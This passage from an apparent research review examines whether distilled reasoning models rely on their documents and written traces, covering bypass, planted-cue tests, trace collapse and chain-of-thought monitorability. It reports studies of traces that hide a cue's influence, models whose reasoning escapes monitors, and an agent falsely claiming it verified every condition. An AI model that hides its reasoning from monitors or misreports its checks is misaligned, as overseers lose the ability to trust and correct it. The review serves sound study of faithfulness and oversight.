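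The distilled student did worse only when the content of the evidence changed. It kept almost all of its gain when Xu and colleagues paraphrased the relevant passage. When they deleted the evidence, it correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%. On PeerQA, whose questions come from peer reviews, on-policy distillation produced the same trade-off, raising original accuracy by 2.1 points and lowering counterfactual accuracy by 2.6.

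Bypass increased most on questions where the untrained student already strongly preferred the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference without showing the student the document, then divided the questions into quarters by its strength. On-policy distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest.

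The share of the student's written claims that the document supported also fell, from 69.8% to 57.0%. Experts who checked a subset found that the unsupported share rose from 28.5% to 38.3%. This measure differs slightly from step correctness in the medical study, because a claim can be true and still have no support in the document.

Bypass doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful either, because a student that answers from memory may write the remembered fact in its trace and use it to reach the answer.

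### Showing the teacher the evidence

Ordinary training data do little to make the student model rely on the document rather than its memory. If each question appears with only one document, a student that memorizes the answers can fit the training text as well as one that uses the documents.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. In two of them, the teacher received extra help finding the evidence, while the student saw only the question and the document.

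| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Teacher told which paragraphs matter | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 68.2% |
| Teacher shown the exact passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |
| Forward measure, softened probabilities | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% | 66.4% |

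Showing the teacher the exact passage more than reversed the damage, and the student beat its untrained version on every metric. But someone has to mark the passage for every training question. Switching to the forward measure needs no marking, but it lost the accuracy gain that was the reason for distilling.

Giving a teacher extra information can cause problems, as it did when models wrote reasoning to fit a known answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher. Extra information is safer when the student can recover it from its own input, as it can in Xu and colleagues' method, where the marked passage is already in the student's document.

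Overconfidence is another risk. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student learns its teacher's certainty without the information behind it. After distillation with one method, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 48. The student was still badly overconfident, but these figures don't show that distillation made the problem worse.

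### Training on paired documents

The other remedy is to train on both versions of each document. Xu and colleagues combine on-policy distillation on the two versions with a penalty for ranking the wrong answer too high:

L = ½ (L₀ + L₁) + λ · L(pair),

L(pair) = max(0, m − s₀(a₀) + s₀(a₁)) + max(0, m − s₁(a₁) + s₁(a₀)).

L₀ and L₁ are the distillation losses for the original and edited documents, and a₀ and a₁ are the answers those documents support. The score s₀(a₁) is the average log probability per token that the student assigns to a₁ given the original document, and the other scores are defined the same way. The margin m is 0.2 and the weight λ is 0.5.

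Suppose the student reads the original share page and scores $1,950 at −0.5 and $1,300 at −0.9. The right answer, $1,950, leads by 0.4, so there is no penalty. On the edited page, the student scores $1,950 at −0.6 and $1,300 at −0.8. $1,950 is now the wrong answer but still leads by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4. A student that ignored the page would give the same scores both times, and its total penalty across the two pages would be at least 0.4.

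| Training on paired documents | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation without the penalty | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers only, no teacher | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 63.8% |
| Distillation with the penalty | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

The full method kept 85% of standard distillation's gain on the original documents and recovered 66% of the loss on the edited ones. Across both datasets and two student sizes, it kept 80–85% of the gain and recovered 54–66% of the loss. The repair is useful but incomplete, since the untrained student still did better on the edited documents and had less bypass.

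When trained on the edited documents without the penalty, the student repeated the old answer less often (bypass) but didn't find the new one more often (counterfactual accuracy). Fine-tuning on the correct answers for both documents, with no teacher, came within a point of the full method's counterfactual accuracy, so much of the recovery seems to come from learning which answer goes with which document. The test documents contain the same kinds of edit as the training pairs, so the benefit may be smaller when evidence changes in other ways.

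Pairs may help accuracy more when training data are scarce. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) distilled question-answering models with as few as 32 pairs of original and minimally edited passages. With T5 students, this raised exact-match scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, by 8.8 points over distillation on original passages alone. These scores measure ordinary answer accuracy, not how much the pairs reduced bypass.

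### What retrieval and checking might change

Jiang et al. and Xu et al. both used a single model as the teacher. A pipeline could instead look up a medical claim before including it in a trace, or have a critic compare each claim with the document. This should produce better training text, but retrieval alone doesn't guarantee sound reasoning steps.

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined 500 runs of Search-R1 on each of three question-answering datasets. Among the runs with right answers, 80.4% on HotpotQA, 56.3% on MuSiQue and 44.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA were free of errors. The MuSiQue figure covers only about 56 runs, because the agent rarely got those questions right. Many of the faulty runs included unsupported claims. These agents were not distilled students, but a pipeline that filtered their runs by final answer would train a student on these errors.

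Agents can also fail to use what they find. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that retrieve documents and then answer without opening them. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent found the right essay title but falsely reported that it had independently verified every condition in the question. A student model trained on that report would learn to claim it had made checks that it hadn't.

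Checking individual steps looks more promising. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSE, a system that uses a model's internal activity to flag steps that are probably false, then retrieves information and has the model rewrite them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedMCQA from 57.0% to 81.7%. GPT-5.1 wrote the retrieved statements, so part of the gain probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a separate verifier that searches medical documents before deciding whether a trace contains an error. A pipeline could use either approach to clean its traces before training.

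A student trained on clean traces may still not produce clean ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's steps were far more accurate than its student's. A student that works alone also lacks the pipeline's search engine and critic. If it keeps a search tool, it could look facts up, but it might rely on its memory over the results, as Xu and colleagues' student did with documents.

Little work has measured how pipeline distillation affects step errors and bypass. Sun and colleagues had a verifier check the medical facts in ReasonMed's traces, but evaluated their students on accuracy and response length. An audit like Jiang and colleagues' could show whether those students also write fewer false steps. Luo and colleagues already test AgentArk's students on QASPER, so adding edited documents to test for bypass would be a fairly small extension. Either test would also need a comparison student trained on a single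 model's traces for the same questions.

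## Whether the student's answer depends on its written reasoning

An audit can show that a student's steps are false, but not whether the student used them. To test this, researchers alter the trace or the question and check whether the answer changes.

### Five tests

Suppose a student without tools gets the share question and writes: "The 2015 price was $20, so $300 buys 15 shares. The 2020 price was $130. 15 × 130 = 1,950." It then answers $1,950.

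The simplest test is to ask for the answer before any reasoning. If the student immediately gives $1,950, it doesn't need the trace to reach that answer, though it may still use the trace when it writes one, perhaps to rule out another price. If it first gives $1,400 and moves to $1,950 after reasoning, writing the trace changed the answer, but the change could come from the extra computation rather than from anything in the text.

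Researchers can also cut the trace short and ask for the answer then. A student that answers $1,950 right after "15 shares" can't have taken the 2020 price from its trace, because the trace hasn't mentioned it yet. This test assumes that the student produces a forced answer the same way it produces a normal one, which isn't always true.

Altering a step gives more specific evidence. Suppose we change $130 to $140 and delete everything after it, so that the student can't copy the old answer from "15 × 130 = 1,950" further down. If the student computes from its trace, it should now reach 15 × 140 = $2,100. If it still answers $1,950, it either didn't use the trace or corrected the error, and we would have to read what it wrote next to guess which. Some researchers remove a step instead, which is easier to automate but gives no particular new answer to check for.

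Another approach, which Jiang and colleagues used on their medical student model, is to track the probability of the eventual answer from step to step. A flat probability suggests the answer was settled from the start. A rising probability is harder to interpret, since any trace that ends by stating the answer, as in "so it comes to $1,950", will raise it at the last step.

These four tests measure how much the student's answer relies on the trace, but none of them would reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. To look for one, researchers plant a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is $2,100", and keep the cases where the student switches to the cued answer. If the trace doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason, it is unfaithful in at least that respect. A trace that does give it passes the test for that cue but could still omit other influences.

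### How often reasoning changes the answer

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models for answers before and after reasoning, tracked the probability of the final answer, and planted cues. The questions were all multiple-choice and covered common sense, deduction from short stories, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. The researchers mostly chose tasks where earlier work had found little benefit from chains of thought.

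| Type of model | Models | Answers that changed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-8B | 25% |
| Trained to reason with reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |

The distilled students often corrected a wrong first answer. The models trained with reinforcement learning rarely changed their first answer, but when they did, the change was more likely to be an improvement than a change made by the instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models' final answers were still often as accurate as those of the distilled students.

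The distilled students' first answers may have been little better than guesses. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that these students began with much more uncertainty than the other models, and the students had learned from examples in which long reasoning usually comes before the answer. The questions have two to five options, so a random first guess would differ from the final answer 50% to 80% of the time. A rate of 65% is well within that range. These students do seem to need their traces, but perhaps partly because they are bad at answering without them.

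The probabilities followed a similar pattern. They were mostly flat for instruction-tuned models, except on the hard science questions, but rose for distilled students, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this late jump as a sign that the whole trace was necessary, but a last step that only states the conclusion would produce the same jump.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the students learned general procedures from R1's traces and could apply them to new questions. The students also had no later training on human preferences, which can reward reasoning for how it looks. The researchers did not test either explanation.

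### Traces that steer the answer and omit the reason

For the cue test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues either added a professor's opinion to the question or put the suggested answer in a metadata tag before it. They picked the suggested answer at random. When a model switched to that answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the trace included the cue as a reason, not counting traces that only mentioned it.

If a cue has already decided the answer, the probability of the cued option should be high before the model writes anything. It was high in the models trained with reinforcement learning, even when their traces acknowledged the cue. In two of the distilled students, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probability often rose as they wrote traces that never acknowledged the cue. Their written reasoning helped lead them to the cued option but omitted the cue's influence.

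In the share example, suppose the question includes the professor's answer of $2,100. The student writes that the 2020 price was $140, multiplies by 15 and answers $2,100. If we change the $140 back to $130 and let the student continue, it answers $1,950, so it passes the alteration test. But it only wrote $140 because that figure leads to the professor's answer, and a reader of the trace would conclude that it had misremembered the share price.

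This is why reliance isn't enough for faithfulness. Altering a step tests whether the answer depends on the trace, but the cue acted earlier, by influencing what went into the trace. A trace can also be informative without affecting the answer. If a model writes "the professor says $2,100, so I'll go with that," its answer may have been fixed before it wrote anything, but the trace would be far more useful to someone checking the model.

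The cue results cover two kinds of cue, and only the cases where the cue worked. They show that these students can write traces that influence their answers but leave out something important. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that omissions may look different when no cue has been planted.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach a much gloomier conclusion about most models. They had 16 models reason step by step, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and *sufficiency* is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer by themselves. Their overall score is

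S = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If a trace has six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which is enough alone to produce the answer, S is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for judging whether film reviews are positive and for GSM8K.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
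| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when individual sentences rarely matter and the trace doesn't improve accuracy. They conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that training with reinforcement learning makes the steps matter.

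A model can use its trace and still have a low necessity if the trace contains more than one route to the answer. If we delete "the 2020 price was $130" from the share trace, the model can still read the price in "15 × 130 = 1,950". Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k separate routes should have a necessity of at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, so it doesn't rule out two.

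Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, yet deleting a single sentence from its trace almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and say the reasoning steps are interchangeable. Someone who tested the model only by removing the whole trace would conclude that it relies on the trace completely.

The high scores are more suspicious. In the sufficiency test on film reviews, the prompt contains the review as well as the single sentence of reasoning, and there are only two possible answers. Random guessing would match the original answer half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. It is hard to see how a capable model could do that by reasoning. The software may have failed to find an answer in many of its replies and counted each of those as a change. A similar error had already occurred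 in this study, when a faulty parser gave Claude Opus a necessity score of 73% on a news-sorting task. The corrected score was 3.5%.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The models that Basu and Chakraborty label "DeepSeek-R1-32B" and "DeepSeek-R1-70B" are R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, according to their methods section. DeepSeek fine-tuned these students on R1's output and used reinforcement learning only on R1 itself, but Basu and Chakraborty count the students as trained with reinforcement learning. The 32B model is also one of the three distilled students that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested.

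| | Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Basu and Chakraborty |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | No reasoning and full reasoning | Full reasoning and the same with one sentence deleted |
| Distilled students | Answer changed in 65% of cases | Answer changed for 36–93% of sentences |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, 24% | o4-mini, 74–88% on five of six tasks |
| Tasks for the distilled students | Common sense, stories, law, science | Film reviews, school mathematics, news topics |

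The percentages aren't comparable, because one counts questions and the other counts sentences. The two studies also report no common task for the distilled students. Both find that R1's students depend on their traces more than most models do, and the doubts about answer extraction apply to only one of the studies.

The two studies' results on reinforcement learning seem to conflict, but they tested different models in different ways. Once the R1 students are moved to the right category, Basu and Chakraborty's case for reinforcement learning depends mainly on o4-mini, whose scores are the strangest in the table. Nemotron-Ultra, which they put in the group without such training, scored almost 89% on mathematics. A more natural conclusion from both studies would be that imitating R1's long traces can make a student dependent on writing its own traces.

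### What students take over from the teacher

A student might depend on its trace in the same way as its teacher, or it might have learned to write similar text but use it differently. Two studies investigate this by examining the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the token a language model is writing.

Some attention heads repeatedly attend to a few sentences in a trace, often ones about planning or doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) ran a teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a student, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same 128 traces, all generated by the teacher. For each model, they ranked the sentences by how much attention these heads gave them.

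| Agreement between student and teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, ranking of all sentences (correlation) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| MATH, overlap of the top five | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, ranking of all sentences (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MMLU, overlap of the top five | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in either. On MATH, the two models shared about 2.5 of their five key sentences before distillation and 2.9 after it. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement was there before the student learned from this teacher. The increase could also come from the student getting used to long mathematical text in general. And since both models were reading the teacher's traces, the result doesn't show which sentences matter to the student's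 own answers.

Their practical aim was to stop people from distilling a model without permission. Deleting the key sentences from published traces made the traces worse training data for several students. That suggests these sentences help a student learn, but it doesn't show whether the student relies on them afterwards.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, went further and intervened on the attention heads. The task was to assign diagnosis codes to a hospital discharge summary from 5,651 candidates. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice happens at a particular token. Saha Roy disabled some heads at that token, or transplanted their output into the model while it processed another patient's summary. Disabling eight of the 1,600 heads removed 62% of the teacher's preference for the first letter it had chosen. Transplanting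 the output of those eight restored 67% of it.

One attention head in the teacher attended to similar codes earlier in the trace, and blocking that attention removed the head's effect, so the trace does influence the choice of code. But when Saha Roy replaced the earlier code, using a different code had no detectably different effect from using filler. The edit might have disrupted the model without changing anything it was using. Altering any step could do the same, so a change to a predicted answer, such as $2,100, is better evidence that the model uses the step than a change alone.

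Saha Roy then trained two students on the teacher's traces. A second version of the training, called MISTILL, also rewarded them for attending to the same parts of the text as the teacher at the tokens where the teacher made its choices. For each student, the table shows how much of a choice between two similar codes its own 40 most influential heads could restore after a transplant.

| Student | Untrained | Ordinary distillation | MISTILL |
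|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Ordinary distillation on traces had little effect on this. MISTILL made the choice much easier to locate in SmolLM3, but neither student became detectably better at coding than with ordinary distillation. The advantage persisted when the students wrote their own traces, although SmolLM3 produced a usable answer for only 29% of summaries.

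MISTILL students attended more to the passages that human coders had marked as evidence for a code. But in 33 cases where the evidence was edited to point to another code, they were not detectably more responsive to the change than students trained with ordinary distillation. Attention to a sentence, in a document or in a trace, is weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

In the same study, the teacher could name the right first letter in 36% of cases when forced to answer before it would normally have written that letter, typically seven tokens early. Disabling the heads behind the forced answer had less than a quarter as much effect on the letter the teacher wrote without being forced as it had on the forced answer. The two answers came largely from different heads, so if a model can answer when its trace is cut short, that doesn't necessarily mean it had already decided.

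### When a student stops writing its reasoning or needing it

Further training can remove the trace altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate trace. They counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace.

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the rate on chemistry questions fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training run would have looked successful. The reasoning may have moved into the answer, because the training answers put an explanation before the final result, but a monitoring system that reads the trace would find no reasoning in it.

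The damage extended to mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems and solved 80% overall. It solved 98% of the problems with a valid trace, which implies that it solved about 53% of the rest. The problems it skipped reasoning on might have been harder, but the gap is large enough to suggest the model still needed its traces for mathematics.

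Small formatting choices had large effects. The third model, a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1, lost all its chemistry traces when the training text left out the tags that normally surround the reasoning, but kept 71% of them when the text included the tags with nothing between them. Twist and colleagues also tried excluding the empty tags from the loss, much as agent builders mask observations, and this preserved many of the traces in most models. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini to the training data preserved nearly all of the Llama student's traces, but it failed with Olmo-3-7B, which then produced valid traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems.

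This is a practical risk for pipeline distillation, since builders often have answers without usable reasoning, as happened with the drafts REDIST couldn't repair. Twist and colleagues measured only whether a trace was present, so their remedies don't ensure that a surviving trace is faithful.

A student can also keep writing traces that it no longer needs. OpenAI studied two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling its chain of thought. The first improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning or training on model-generated data. The researchers call both imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing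 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Both trends can affect distillation, and the student's base model may matter as much as the traces. The R1 students that depended so heavily on their reasoning were built on base models from 2024. A student built on a current base model might rely on its trace much less, even with the same training data. The test would have to be repeated to know whether the 65% figure still holds.

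### Training for faithful traces

People who distil models have worried about this since at least 2023, when Peifeng Wang and colleagues published *SCOTT*. Their method added counterfactual examples, in which the reasoning leads to a different answer and the student has to give that answer. In the share example, the student would see a trace containing $140 and learn to answer $2,100.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, proposed CasCoD, which separates the two things a student has to learn:

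L = (1 − α) · L(q → r) + α · L(q, r → a).

The student learns to write the rationale r from the question q, without the answer in the target text, and separately learns to give the answer a from q and r. This is meant to keep it from settling on an answer first and fitting the rationale to it. The best results came with α around 0.3, which puts more weight on the rationale.

To measure faithfulness, Dai and colleagues had a second model, the simulator, guess the student's answer with and without its rationale. If the simulator guesses right 50% of the time from the question alone and 86% of the time with the rationale, the score is 36. These are the averages with ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators:

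| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| CasCoD | 36.2 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought distillation | 35.3 |
| SCOTT | 32.8 |
| Hsieh and colleagues' separate rationales and labels | 3.3 |

CasCoD led by less than a point, and it had no lead when ChatGPT was the simulator. SCOTT did worse than ordinary distillation here. Hsieh and colleagues' method scored very low, which makes sense because separate outputs can easily disagree.

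The score measures whether the answer can be predicted from the rationale. It can't show how the student reached that answer, because the simulator has no access to the student model itself. The trace with the made-up $140 would score very high, because anyone who read it would correctly predict $2,100.

Newer methods reward something closer to reliance on the written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty propose removing a random step during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model if its answer changes. They tried this on a 1.5B student with 200 problems and report a higher average reward, but they didn't measure again after training whether the steps were necessary for the answer. I worry that a model could earn this reward by becoming so fragile that removing any step changes its answer, without using the steps properly.

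*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output, measured as mutual information. Suppose a model would answer $1,950 half the time and $2,100 half the time, and its trace always shows which answer it will give. The trace then carries one bit of information about the answer, while a vague trace that fits either answer carries none. The training needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers accept that no objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its trace.

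In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the method improved monitoring of three models whose traces had been damaged in different ways, including by compression and by training against a monitor. In undamaged models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace and made the trace more relevant to the final answer. This is the most promising result of the group. But the made-up $140 also makes $2,100 much easier to predict, so the reward alone doesn't require the trace to mention the professor.

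A planted-cue test is therefore still necessary after such training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a similar test to compare supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation on three models. It evaluates the trained models on twelve tasks in which the researchers change the input in a known way, and uses three monitors to read the traces.

### Testing the students of pipelines

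All the distilled students in these experiments learned from a single model's traces. The four team-distillation papers, AgentArk, MaskSearch, Chain-of-Agents and ReasonMed, base their claims on accuracy and on how good the reasoning looks. So there is very little direct evidence on whether a student distilled from a pipeline relies on the reasoning it writes. For students that keep their tools, another question is whether their actions follow from their thoughts.

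The standard tests could also give the wrong result for a student that corrects errors in its trace. AgentArk and Chain-of-Agents favour traces in which an agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. A student that learned this well might see $140 in its altered trace, write "Wait, the price was $130" and answer $1,950. An automatic scorer would take the unchanged answer as a sign that the student ignored its trace, even though the student had read the trace closely enough to correct it. To separate the two cases, researchers could alter a number that the student can only get from the trace, such as the share price of an invented company.

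Cues may matter even more. A student trained on Agentic-Ideation's public thoughts is trained to write reasons that leave out the real one (the reference idea), though it never saw that idea. Researchers could easily test whether this makes the student less likely to acknowledge a professor's opinion. They could train a second student on the successful unguided trajectories, give both students the same cues, and count how often each gives the cue as its reason.

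## Whether tool-using models act on the reasoning they write

When a student model keeps its tools, a log shows which searches it ran and what they returned, but not whether its written reasoning led to those searches.

A tool-using model's reasoning may not support the conclusion it states, or its action may not match that conclusion. Suppose a question requires both the 2015 and 2020 prices, and an agent has found only the first. If it writes "I have the 2015 price, so I can answer now" and then answers, its action matches its conclusion, but the conclusion is wrong. If it writes "I still need the 2020 price" and answers anyway, it has reached the right conclusion but not acted on it.

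*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) makes a similar split for agents that operate phones. For search agents, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) proposes three checks. Each query should follow from a gap that the previous thought identified, each new thought should use the search results properly, and the last thought should support the answer. These checks show whether the parts of a trajectory are consistent with each other, but not whether one caused the next.

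### The two steps in poker

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in simulated Texas Hold'em. The players were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, with no distillation or other fine-tuning. Each agent stated its decision in a fixed-format tag, then gave its action to the simulator. The table shows how often the two differed under each method a program used to identify the stated decision.

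| Model | Decision guessed from free text | Decision read from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too little text to measure | 1.4% |

The free-text program took the last phrase that sounded like a decision, so it would read "I should raise, though some players would think it best to call" as a call. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from the program. But the tag comes just before the action, so an agent can pass this test by copying one word, whether or not its earlier reasoning affected the action.

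Wang examined the agents' reasoning by having them write out their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it. With $50 in the pot and $10 to pay, they are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and copied out the rule, which required a raise, but then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

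Of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify, 38% came from bad estimates of the chance of winning, 33% came from misapplying the rule, and 29% were close decisions. All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, and misapplications made up 8% of its errors.

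Wang calls this the agent's own rule, but it came from the prompt. Haiku may have copied the rule and then decided on other grounds. If so, the remark about marginal strength is the most informative part of the trace, even though it contradicts the rule.

A test of a distilled agent should therefore have the agent write its intended action in a fixed format, and check separately whether the agent's reasoning supports that action. Without the fixed format, the test can mistake parsing errors for unfaithfulness. If it only compares the stated decision with the action, it will miss cases like Haiku's call.

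### Changing the reasoning to change the action

Stronger evidence comes from editing the reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, without distilling or fine-tuning it. The model has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text, and it reasons before each move.

The researchers took the start of the reasoning for one grid position, placed it after a different position, and made the model choose a move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the position in its prompt. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's choice when its first choice had a probability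 below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall, though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same grid. The researchers selected these cases because they were failures. Since the reports came from separate questions and not from the traces, they don't show that the model wrote "blocked" in its reasoning and then ignored it.

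Mouseli and Moayedi (*Computation, Not Memory*, 2026) found a similar dependence on the text in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, again without fine-tuning them. Their agents had to archive unlocked files while background events switched locks on or off without announcing the new setting. Qwen3-8B broke the rule against touching locked files in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning, and in about 2% with reasoning. Filler of the same length didn't give this benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock set differently, the agents acted on that reasoning even when it conflicted with their own history.

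This dependence can also cause errors when earlier reasoning goes out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B correctly recorded in its notes that a file was unlocked, and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the file in 31 cases with the notes and 10 without them. When the notes were present, fresh reasoning reduced the number of cases from 31 to 21.

Reasoning may also help a model act on what it knows. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested existing models on a benchmark that included a group of tasks that all required a tool. On these tasks, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed the tool but didn't call it. This was more common than calling the tool without judging that it was needed, by 42.6 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

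### Mismatches in long tasks

An agent has many chances to depart from its stated plan during a long task. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 logged runs of three bug-fixing agents and labelled by hand whether each action fitted the thought before it. They trained no models, so this too is evidence about undistilled agents.

| Agent | Mismatched steps in successful runs | Mismatched steps in failed runs |
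|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

These per-step rates add up over long runs. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps. At 1.4% per step, about 43% of runs that long would contain at least one mismatch, and 12 of the 30 failed runs did. Only one of its ten successful runs did, but those averaged 22 steps. So failed runs are more likely to contain a mismatch partly because they are longer.

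A single mismatch between reasoning and action can still disrupt a run. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix, set out to refine it, and submitted an empty fix instead. The confusion lasted until step 38. In the same run, it wrote that all the tests had passed, and one step later that the bug was still there. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

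OpenHands was also one of the teachers for Agentic-R1. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, keeping only successful runs would remove most of the mismatched steps, but a student model trained on the remaining runs would still be trained on some steps in which the agent writes one intention and acts on another.

### Training on calls that worked

The evidence from fine-tuned models is more relevant to distillation but is a less direct test of the link between thoughts and actions. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) creates training data by running tool calls before writing the question they answer. For the share question, the system would first choose a chain of tools to find the company, fetch two prices and calculate the value. It would run the chain and keep it only if every call worked. A language model would then write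 a question that the chain answers, a rationale for the calls, and the answer.

About 81% of the chains ran successfully. Their calls and observations have high source fidelity because they record real executions. The rationales have no source fidelity because a search program chose the tools before anyone had written a question.

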